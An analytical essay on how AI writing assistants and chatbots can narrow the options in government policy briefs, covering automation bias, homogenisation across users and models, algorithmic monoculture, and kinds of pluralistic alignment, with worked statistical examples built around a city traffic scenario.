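*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who write with AI suggestions, offers some evidence about how an omission could affect a user's decision. It describes writers evaluating and elaborating on what the AI presents instead of searching their memory for ideas. An official working this way might improve all four charging schemes on a chatbot's list and feel that she has worked hard on the brief. She would not think about the local shops, because she would be judging the items on the list instead of asking what else could be there.

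Part of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily. In work on policy evaluation quoted by AlgorithmWatch, Medaglia divides it into errors of commission, such as accepting an AI-generated finding and sidelining evidence against it, and errors of omission, such as not seeking alternatives, assuming the system must be right.

Errors of commission are easier to study. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* includes a task in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 32.7 per cent of cases when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3 per cent when it agreed. Some of that deference may be sensible, because the researchers had told participants that the AI was trained for the task and a second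 opinion is useful evidence about faces, though it is much weaker evidence about how much a city should care about its shopkeepers.

A direct test of omission would not be difficult. Half of the officials would list traffic options alone. The other half would start from a chatbot's list that does not mention access for local shops, and would be free to add whatever they liked. Suppose that 40 per cent of those working alone mention the shops but only 15 per cent of those with the list do (both figures are invented). A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference:

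n ≈ 7.84 × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.40 − 0.15)² ≈ 46

The constant 7.84 reflects the 80 per cent chance and the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The experiment would need about 92 officials, roughly half as many as Guo and colleagues recruited. A smaller difference would require more officials, about 350 in each group if the list reduced mentions of the shops only from 40 to 30 per cent.

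### Warnings and knowledge of AI

In their experiment with four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*) that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci said the team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have had some success against misinformation.

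The difference may be that a false claim gives the reader something definite to reject. A person told that an assistant is biased still has to work out in which direction and by how much, and most participants saw nothing wrong with the suggestions they were given. A general notice under a chat window would probably help even less when the assistant leaves out an option, since the notice doesn't supply it. The researchers now wonder whether a warning has to appear next to the biased suggestion. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, but these experiments did not test that habit.

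Noticing the bias without a warning does not seem to offer much protection either. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54 per cent of participants with a slanted model recognised the slant, and they moved about as far as those who did not. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on warnings, because the groups were small enough to hide a moderate difference and people may have noticed the slant because they felt themselves moving.

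Knowledge of AI is slightly more promising. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on conservative topics, and parts of the budget task showed faint signs of the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues suggest that education could be a more robust remedy than changing the models. That goes well beyond their evidence, because nobody assigned participants to learn about AI, and people who claim to know a lot about it may differ from others in age, education or how readily they change their minds. A proper test would train a random half of a department in AI and then repeat the budget task with everyone.

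### From volunteers to officials

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer from an online panel. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned officials, legislators or judges to language models with different values and recorded their decisions.

A few studies come close to testing whether a model's values reach the user's decision. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes an experiment with working judges, only about a quarter of whom had ever used a language model. The researchers also examined whether the tool affected attitudes towards gender or religion in the judges' written opinions. But they varied access to the tool but not its values, so the experiment can't show how a tool with different leanings would have affected those opinions.

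*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context (2025)* reports a trial in which staff of a public body did tasks with documents or data. The researchers scored how well the staff performed, which does not show whose priorities their work reflected. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions? (2026)* uses real bills from the Romanian parliament, but it tests six models as advisers and does not study legislators' decisions.

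In real cases, judges in Virginia used software that scored how likely an offender was to reoffend and recommended alternatives to jail, such as probation, for people at low risk. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that, in an analysis of more than 50,000 convictions, judges who relied on the tool imposed much less jail time. This suggests that legally trained professionals act on a machine's advice even when making serious decisions. But a risk score is a single recommendation that judges are meant to consider, and the study observed existing practice without assigning the tool at random.

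So we can only infer what happens in government, and some differences suggest that the effects are smaller there. Officials usually know their subject. In Guo and colleagues' study, a participant with 19 years of experience in the problem's field rejected the assistant's solution, while others said they deferred to it because the topic was new to them. Officials also have colleagues, lawyers and lobbyists who will object to a one-sided brief. And the researchers slanted their models on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to test what a strong slant could do, and 86 per cent of the full sentences their assistant suggested supported the intended side. Commercial chatbots are rarely that consistent, and how far they lean by default has to be measured separately.

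The models are also several generations old. Newer ones may give more balanced or more convincing lists, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

Other differences could make the assistant's influence on officials stronger. Officials often write under time pressure, and in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the assistant's slant had more effect on posts that people finished quickly. On a scale from −1 to 1, it moved posts written in under 160 seconds by 0.38 and posts that took four to six minutes by 0.20. This does not prove that haste increases the influence, because accepting suggestions also helps people finish sooner. But the slant was still clear in the slower posts, so a little extra time is unlikely to remove it.

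All of these experiments measured effects during a single short session or soon after it. This is a serious gap if the worry is that officials will gradually come to think like their chatbots. It matters less for the brief, which may go to the minister the next morning. An option the official has copied into the brief stays there even if her own opinion later reverts. For this reason, and because adoption requires only a deadline and a usable paragraph, it probably carries over to government better than the other effects.

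The brief then passes to people who never saw the conversation. AlgorithmWatch, drawing on the Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that chatbot answers could reach senior officials and ministers without anyone along the way considering the trade-offs. Each reader may assume that someone below has already considered them. The minister may also misjudge what her official thinks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions (2026)* treats this kind of distortion as a separate problem from changes to the text itself. None of the experiments with volunteers had a second reader, so they can't show whether a chain of officials corrects a slant or reinforces it.

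Whether a shift in weights changes the decision depends on how close the decision was. In the scoring example for the traffic brief, charging and public transport tie when the weight on efficiency is about 0.57. A minister who starts at 0.60 prefers charging, by 6.4 to 6.2. If a conversation with an equality-minded assistant lowers her weight to 0.55, she prefers public transport, by 6.35 to 6.2. A colleague whose weight falls by the same amount, from 0.80 to 0.75, still prefers charging, by 7.0 to 5.75.

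## Testing whether many users end up with the same ideas

If one official's chatbot leaves local shops out of a traffic brief, the minister may still hear about them from another official, but she may not if both officials used the same model. Such shared omissions can become more common even as each brief improves.

Suppose that ten options for city traffic are worth considering and that five officials each send the minister a list. Working alone, each official thinks of four options, more or less at random. Each option then has a 0.6 chance of being missing from any one list and a 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 chance of being missing from all five, so the minister sees about 9.2 of the ten on average. With a chatbot, each official lists six options, but they are the same six, so the minister sees about three fewer options even though every list is longer.

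Researchers use the term homogenisation when different users' ideas or texts become more alike because they use similar models. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) compares this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from doing something that leaves the group worse off. An official who sees only her own list can't tell that it has become more like other users' lists.

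### Measuring sameness

To test for homogenisation, researchers give people the same task, randomly assign some of them to use a model, and collect everyone's ideas. They then measure how similar the ideas are within each group.

The usual method starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors measures how closely their directions match:

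similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the denominator corrects for the lengths of the vectors. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little to do with each other. Real vectors often have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a cordon charge has the vector (3, 1), a parking levy (2, 1) and a new bus line (1, 3), the charge and the levy score 0.99, the levy and the bus line 0.71, and the charge and the bus line 0.60. The average for the three pairs is 0.77. Researchers average the scores of all pairs in the group with the model and of all pairs in the group without it, then compare the two averages.

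Cosine similarity also responds to topic, length and tone, so two texts can score highly without sharing an idea. An alternative is to have people or a language model sort the texts by idea and count the groups. But a plain count can overstate diversity when most texts share one idea. If four offices propose a charge and one proposes buses, the count is two, but the "effective number" of ideas, which accounts for how unevenly they occur, is only about 1.65.

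The result also depends on whose ideas researchers compare. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models*, compared people using ChatGPT with people using Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards meant to provoke new ideas. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool, but different ChatGPT users had more similar ideas than different card users did. An official who checks only her own list for variety could therefore miss this similarity.

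### Experiments with people

The best-known brainstorming experiments seemed to show a benefit from ChatGPT. Lee and Chung asked people to suggest gifts, design toys or find new uses for household items, using ChatGPT, a web search or no help. Each person submitted one idea. Outside judges rated the ideas produced with ChatGPT 15 per cent more creative on average, according to Rice Magazine's *ChatGPT's Creative Side*. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, reproduced the main results from the original data, with effects between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations.

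Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed these experiments in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), comparing the ideas with one another instead of judging them one at a time. Ideas from ChatGPT users were less varied across five experiments, and the drop was statistically significant in 37 of 45 comparisons, as the Mack Institute reports in *New in Nature*. When participants were asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's, while none of the ideas from people without ChatGPT did. Nine ChatGPT users independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

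The castle is an extreme case, and the 45 comparisons come from only five experiments, so they are not independent. The models are also old. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still much less varied than people's. Still, the same data show that judges can prefer the individual ideas while the group's ideas become less varied.

Doshi and Hauser had found the same combination in fiction. They asked 293 writers for a short story and let some get one idea from a model and others up to five. The blogger Jason Lee (2026) reports the figures in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*. Readers rated stories by writers who could get up to five ideas 8.1 per cent more novel than stories by unaided writers. The stories in that group were also more similar to one another, by 8.9 per cent of the range of similarity among unaided stories. For writers who could get only one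 idea, the increase was 10.7 per cent, so a choice of AI ideas did little to reduce the similarity.

A model can also make the writing of different groups more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Across all pairs of Indian and American texts on the same topic, the average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

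To find out which group's writing had shifted, they compared each group's writing with AI suggestions to the other group's unaided writing. Indians' writing moved towards Americans' by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans' moved towards Indians' by 0.12. Indians writing about Diwali without AI often described worship and other rituals. With AI, they tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would suit many festivals.

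The similarity test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats pairs of texts as unrelated, even though each text appears in dozens of pairs. Agarwal and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on counting pairs, in which they trained a simple program to predict each writer's country. It was right for 90.6 per cent of unaided texts and 83.5 per cent of texts written with suggestions, a barely statistically significant drop (p = 0.03).

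The typical effect seems modest. Jason Lee describes a 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which pooled 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. Outside the laboratory, Liu (2026), in *AI与人*, reports on an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which became more alike in content and style after ChatGPT's release. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because other things also changed in those years.

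### Models from different developers

Five offices could try to avoid the problem by using five companies' chatbots, but this would only help if the chatbots had different ideas.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' answers were to 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of iPhone cases shared several phrases word for word. The developers' training data probably overlap, but the developers' secrecy makes it hard to establish why the answers are so similar.

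Jiang and colleagues compared the 0.81 with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas. The typical score was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

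Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some remains. The remaining similarity is easier to see in a count of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river, down from 90.2 per cent for the older models. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell how much of this concentration the models added. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up on them because they suspected most came from chatbots.

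*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), by Wenger and Kenett, compares models with people on standard creativity tests, such as finding unusual uses for an object. Liu reports that the study tested 22 models and 102 people, and that the models' ideas were individually more original than people's but more alike as a set. *IDEAFix* (2026) is closer to office work because it tests models on problems set out in a brief. Models from different providers heavily favoured digital and technological solutions, so five such chatbots might all suggest a traffic app to the minister.

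Models might also agree because an answer is good. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examined how 72 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Much of the models' apparently excessive agreement disappeared once the researchers accounted for some questions being easier than others. But the same adjustment can hide real similarity. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, shared mistakes were attributed to difficult questions, and the models seemed independent until other models were added to the comparison. For the traffic question, the useful comparison would be with well-informed people who had not used a chatbot. If nearly all of them also propose a congestion charge, it is unremarkable that five models do.

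### Wording, ideas and values

"More alike" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

| What becomes alike | How it would look in five traffic briefs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same phrases and structure, perhaps with different proposals | Shown in experiments with writers and in comparisons of models |
| Ideas | The same cordon charge in every brief | Shown for small creative tasks, but not for policy teams |
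| Values | Efficiency comes first in every brief, whatever the proposals | Plausible, but not directly measured |

The best evidence that AI suggestions make wording more alike is the leave request in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The content of such emails hardly varies, and they don't mention dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country, so they differ mostly in wording. The program identified the country 82.9 per cent of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60 per cent of the time when they wrote with them. Similar wording is irritating in a brief, but it doesn't remove any of the options.

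When many users end up with the same ideas, there are fewer options to choose from. The toy experiment shows this clearly because the researchers compared what people proposed as well as how they described it. However, inventing a toy from a brick takes much less knowledge than planning a city's transport, and officials have local facts that a chatbot may lack.

It is harder to test whether users end up with the same values, because neither vectors nor counts of ideas measure values. Two offices may propose the same charge for different reasons, or one may propose a charge and the other a new road because both want to get traffic moving. Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire about values to confirm that the Indian and American groups differed, but did not use it to test whether the suggestions made the groups' values more alike.

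A model can change users' attitudes without making them more alike. If a chatbot makes every official care more about efficiency by the same amount, they still disagree as much as before. Their values converge only if the people whose values are furthest from the model's move the most. In the budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the largest shifts came from people whose model was biased against their party, which gives some reason to expect convergence. To find out, researchers would have to measure the spread of values across a whole department, with and without a model.

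### Five offices and one model

The theory of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems that share components, is broader and older than today's chatbots. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied it in hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms that rank applicants separately make different mistakes, so a good applicant whom one firm underrates still has a chance at the other. If both use the same algorithm, they underrate the same person. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the firms can end up with worse hires overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement.

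In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) study the effect on applicants. They define outcome homogenisation as the same people getting a bad result from every decision-maker. In their tests, systems that shared training data reliably produced more of it. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. This matters to ministries, which often add their own instructions to a model they have bought.

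In the traffic case, the local shopkeepers are in the applicant's position. Imagine five offices that each have a 0.2 chance of overlooking them. If the offices work independently, the chance that all five do so is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. If all five take their options from a single answer by one model, they overlook the shops together or not at all, and the chance is 0.2. If they share an answer half the time and work independently otherwise, it is

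0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.10

In each of these cases, one office in five overlooks the shops on average. An inspector who checked the offices one at a time would therefore find no change, even though the risk that nobody mentions the shops has risen at least 300-fold. A better model does not necessarily solve this. If it halves each office's chance of overlooking the shops to 0.1 but all five offices share its answer, the chance that all five overlook them is also 0.1, far above the 0.00032 for offices that err independently at the original rate.

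Sharing also changes what the minister can learn from agreement. Suppose that none of the five briefs mentions access for shops, and she wonders whether it is unimportant here. Suppose also that an office leaves out an important option with probability 0.2 and an unimportant one with probability 0.8. One omission multiplies the odds that access is unimportant by 4. Omissions by five independent offices multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which is nearly conclusive. If the five offices share one answer, their omissions multiply the odds by only 4, as one office's would. If they share an answer half the time and answer independently otherwise, the factor is about 5.6, so even partial sharing removes most of the value of asking five offices.

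*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. This is less reassuring for the five offices, which are supposed to catch one another's omissions, than for employers, who compete for applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is more useful here, compares a single shared algorithm with separate algorithms and with a shared system that pools several. The pooled system did best, followed closely by the separate algorithms, with the single shared algorithm some way behind. A ministry could therefore give everyone the same tool without harm if the tool combined sources that make different mistakes. Pooling would probably help less with models as similar as those in Jiang and colleagues' study.

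### Shared briefings, longer lists and better prompts

The calculation compares chatbot use with perfect independence, but real officials are far from independent because they read the same briefings, attended similar universities and talk to each other. If a common briefing already shapes all five lists 30 per cent of the time, the chance that every office overlooks the shops is about 0.06 before anyone uses a chatbot. If chatbots increase that share to 50 per cent, the chance rises to 0.10. That increase of about two-thirds is serious, but much smaller than the 300-fold increase calculated by assuming independence.

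People who share a source can still come up with different ideas. In the experiments that Meincke and colleagues reanalysed, people who combined their own thinking with a web search came up with the most unique concepts, according to Axios. They all had access to the same web, but they chose what to search for and what to read. People given a departmental briefing have less choice, so this only partly answers the objection. A proper test would give every participant the same briefing and then assign a chatbot to half of them.

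A chatbot often widens the list of an official who would otherwise have stopped at four options, as some defenders of chatbots argue, and for an official who works alone this may be all that matters. Whether it widens the combined list of a group depends on whether officials add the model's options to their own or use them instead. In the example with ten options, the minister saw only six when all five officials replaced their lists with the model's six. If each had kept her own four and added the model's six, the minister would have seen about 9.7, more than the 9.2 she got without a chatbot. In an article by Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke suggests starting with human ideas for a similar reason. The study of writers in the previous section suggests that people who begin with the AI's ideas may never come up with their own.

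Better prompts seem to have a limited effect on the variety of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors with five more adventurous prompts, such as one telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The vectors spread out considerably, and the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. *IDEAFix* also found that prompts made individual ideas more novel while the models' solutions stayed within the same range. A prompt that works for one official may not work for a department, because if the guidance recommends it to all five offices, they could all switch from the cordon charge to the same alternative.

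## Deciding what "diverse" should mean

Whether a list of ideas is diverse enough depends on what the diversity is for. Asking a chatbot for bolder ideas might add a cable car to the traffic brief, but that would not help a shopkeeper whose customers arrive by car. An official may want a better solution to a problem that everyone sees in the same way, to treat residents fairly, or to guard against having the wrong priorities herself. These aims call for different behaviour from the model.

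### Better search

The best-known argument that variety improves solutions comes from Hong and Page (2004). Their paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulates programs searching for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each program checks three fixed distances ahead, such as 1, 4 and 11 places. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when all three checks fail. The next program then continues from there, and the group finishes when no member can find a higher value.

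When the programs could look up to 20 places ahead, ten chosen at random reached an average value of 96.1 out of 100. The ten that performed best alone reached 93.5 as a group, because their similar rules tended to get them stuck in the same places. Choosing at random also lowered the programs' individual ability only slightly. In one run with a shorter range, the best program scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

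Hong and Page offer a theorem to explain this result. It assumes that nobody makes a solution worse, nobody always finds the best one, somebody else can make progress whenever one person is stuck, and one person is better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, a large enough random group outperforms a group of the best individuals.

An example adapted from Romaniega (2023), *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how this works. Suppose that four designs for a congestion charge, A to D, have values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An economist can improve A to B and C to D but cannot improve B. A bus planner can only improve B to C. Starting from a random design, the economist reaches 0.75 on average and the bus planner about 0.69. Three economists with identical ideas still average 0.75, while the economist and the bus planner together always reach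 D.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If no individual can always finish the task and the whole group always can, the group obviously does better. In her example with six different problem solvers, the theorem compares fifty random draws from the six, which almost certainly include all of them, with the best fifty of 10,000 draws, which are probably all copies of one solver. No employer chooses between such groups. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as originally stated, because solvers could keep moving between two equally good solutions without reaching a better one.

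Thompson's criticism of the simulation matters more for brainstorming. When she picked groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness rather than diversity. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the original interpretation and argues that researchers need a clearer measure of diversity. Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) rejects most of Thompson's criticisms but considers her point about randomness valuable. The fairest verdict seems to be that of Reijula and Kuorikoski's *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when.

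The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, uses Hong and Page's work to defend democracy. She argues that including more people brings in more cognitive diversity, meaning different ways of representing a problem, finding solutions and predicting what will happen. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion that leads the others to change a mistaken verdict. Landemore and Sakai's later paper, *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, describes Hong and Page's theorem as more controversial than the older mathematical arguments for majority voting.

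Even if Thompson is wrong, the theorem has a more basic problem when people disagree about values, because it assumes that all the problem solvers rank the solutions in the same way. The economist and the bus planner can take turns because they agree that D is best. If the bus planner cared mainly about equality, he might think the economist's last change made the design worse and undo it. Romaniega notes that this assumption suits technical problems better than democratic politics. Landemore likewise assumes that there is a right choice independent of how people vote, and an abstract of *Democratic Reason* quoted by the P2P Foundation refers to the better answer "within a given context and a set of values".

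The same limit applies to another of Hong and Page's results, which concerns forecasts:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three officials predict that a charge will deter 10, 20 and 30 per cent of drivers, and the true figure is 22. Their average squared error is 70.7 and the variance of their forecasts is 66.7. The squared error of their average forecast, 20, is the difference between the two, which is 4. Romaniega warns that a wider spread does not guarantee a better average, since it usually changes the individual errors too. The officials can at least compare their forecasts with a true figure, but if they instead average the weights they put on efficiency, they can't check the result against a traffic count.

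Values can still help with search indirectly. Hong and Page find it plausible that people's preferences and experience shape how they look for solutions. An official who cares about local shops may think of moving deliveries to the early morning, which would also shorten the queues. The search argument therefore supports collecting ideas from people with different priorities, but only as a means to a goal they share. By that argument, the shopkeepers have no claim to a place in the brief if their ideas do nothing for the traffic.

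### Fair treatment and legitimacy

Fairness more easily explains the shopkeepers' claim to a place. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued that, because people disagree deeply about morality, we should look for principles for AI that they can accept as fair rather than try to settle which moral theory is true. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) similarly asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides. A traffic tool could be accurate, explain its assumptions and follow the ministry's instructions exactly, and still benefit commuters while harming shopkeepers.

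*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that used language models to summarise public comments, combine opinions, stand in for voters or moderate discussions. Lazar and Manuali conclude that where people have unequal power and disagree about morality and politics, models should not replace the fair and transparent procedures that reconcile their interests. They would keep models out of formal decisions but see a use for them in the wider public debate, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

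A ministry's brainstorm falls somewhere between these two settings, because nobody votes in it but it influences what people later vote on. By Lazar and Manuali's reasoning, a model that describes the conflict between commuters and traders should be less troubling than one that resolves it with a compromise, because describing the conflict leaves elected politicians to resolve it.

Virginia Dignum's complaint about the Swedish prime minister, that nobody voted for ChatGPT, is also about legitimacy. The complaint is weak if taken literally, because nobody voted for his economists either. But a parliament can summon an economist, ask why she put charging first and find out who paid for her report, and it cannot question a chatbot in the same way. The chatbot may also be giving the same default answer to many other governments.

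Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, add that only a few wealthy organisations can train powerful models, and that these organisations decide which answers count as helpful or harmful. They point out that OpenAI acknowledged in an early paper on RLHF that no single system could match everyone's preferences. Listing more positions would leave more of the choice to the minister, but would not make the company more accountable.

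### Not knowing which values are right

A minister who cares nothing for public opinion still has a reason to want more than one set of values in the brief, because her own could be mistaken. Suppose that the earlier scoring example had a third option, a smaller charge that pays for buses, which scores 7 for both efficiency and equality. With *w* as the weight on efficiency, the scores are:

- charging: 4 + 4*w*
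- public transport: 8 − 3*w*
- a smaller charge that pays for buses: 7

The third option ranks first for any weight between one-third and three-quarters, so a minister who is torn between 0.4 and 0.7 doesn't need to choose. A model that ranked the options only by efficiency would put charging first, and one that ranked them only by equality would put public transport first. The official would see the advantage of the third option only if the brief assessed the options on both values.

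Real options are seldom so convenient, and scores for different values may not be comparable. When no option does well across the plausible weights, the minister at least learns that her decision depends on a judgement she is unsure about.

This argument doesn't require several values to be right at once. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, distinguish value pluralism, the view that several conflicting values can be legitimate, from monism, the view that there is one ultimate moral truth. A monist can be as unsure as anyone else about what that truth is. If the aim is to avoid a moral mistake, the number of people who hold a position matters less than the reasons for it. For example, clean air in thirty years might deserve a place in the brief even if no current resident put it first.

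### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing models to take account of people's different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds, which match these aims to different degrees.

They start from the idea of a reasonable answer, which has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or the agreement of a significant part of the population. Developers may impose further limits, for example to keep answers safe. The set of all reasonable answers to a question *x* is its Overton window, W(*x*), a term that political scientists use for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if it gives the whole set:

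M(x) = W(x)

It can do this in a single response that brings the answers together.

Under steerable pluralism, a model answers from the perspective it is asked to take. Let A be a set of attributes, such as values, schools of thought or groups of people. A model is steerable with respect to A if, for every attribute *a* in A, its response M(*x*, *a*) to a prompt *x* faithfully reflects *a*.

Distributional pluralism needs a reference population G. The model must give each answer *y* as often as the people in that population do:

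P(y | x, model) = P(y | x, population G)

The traffic brief could concern a city where 40 per cent of residents give top priority to public transport, 25 per cent to congestion charging, 15 per cent to free driving and new roads, 12 per cent to clean air and 8 per cent to access for local shops.

| Kind of pluralism | What a successful model does | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all five positions in one answer | The answer has four charging schemes and no mention of shops |
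| Steerable | When asked to put local shops first, builds the whole case around them | The answer recommends a charge and adds a sentence about shops |
| Distributional | Over many answers, puts public transport first in 40 per cent of them and shops in 8 per cent | Public transport comes first in 90 per cent of the answers |

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. A model that covers the main views may still fail to argue consistently for people with limited mobility, or to give each view as often as residents hold it. Later sections describe the tests for each kind.

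### Matching the kind to the task

An official who asks for a list of options usually reads one answer and starts writing. She needs Overton coverage first, because the other two kinds are poor at revealing what she has overlooked. For example, she can't steer the model towards the shops if she hasn't thought of them.

A distributional model would eventually mention them, but probably not to her. In the imaginary city, an official who asks once has an 8 per cent chance of getting the answer that puts shops first. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, she would have to ask 36 times:

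1 − 0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.95

If five offices each ask once, there is still a 66 per cent chance that none of them gets it, even though the model is working as intended. The model would do better than one that always puts public transport first, but an official who sees only one answer could not tell the two models apart.

A model could instead report the distribution by setting out all five positions and adding that 8 per cent of residents put the shops first. That is a factual claim, which an analyst can check against a survey.

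Coverage also depends on how answers are grouped. The four charging schemes all represent the same position, so a model could list many reasonable answers and still leave out most of the disagreement. In a brief of ordinary length, a model should probably aim to cover the different positions, with one or two policies for each. This departs from the formal definition, which includes every reasonable answer, because nobody would read a list that long.

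Before a meeting with the traders' association, the official already knows who disagrees with her and instead wants to hear their case in full, including their replies to her questions. One paragraph in a balanced overview won't give her that, but a steerable model might. Wu and Bodhwani stress that the answer must be faithful to the position as well as different from the model's default answer. A model could change its tone and mention parking without getting the traders' complaint right.

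Distributional pluralism suits tasks where it matters how common each view is, such as testing a questionnaire before sending it to residents. Someone still has to choose which population the model should match. A charge for driving into the centre affects people from neighbouring towns as well as residents, and including them would change the target distribution.

A model can match the views of a whole population and still be badly wrong about the groups within it, as Wu and Bodhwani show. Suppose that half the residents live in the centre, where 80 per cent support a charge, and half in the suburbs, where 20 per cent do. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50 per cent right. An official who relied on it to decide where to hold a public meeting to reassure opponents would choose the centre, when most of them live in the suburbs.

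A list of options first needs Overton pluralism, the kind researchers have studied least. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by the kind of pluralism they addressed and the people they took as a reference, counting some studies more than once. Of the 38 entries, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism, and only 4 Overton pluralism. One likely reason is that surveys already provide data on how groups answer a question, but no survey contains a complete set of reasonable answers.

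### False balance and the limits of the reasonable

A model that includes every position may make a weak claim look as strong as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger of false balance and propose that models state how much support or certainty each answer has, although they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do so.

Separating values from factual claims solves part of the problem. The case for new roads in the traffic brief relies on the claim that the new lanes won't fill up again. If good evidence from similar cities shows that they do, the model should report this plainly rather than invent a factual dispute. The position then loses much of its practical appeal, but residents can still value driving without paying, though they may need a different policy to serve that value.

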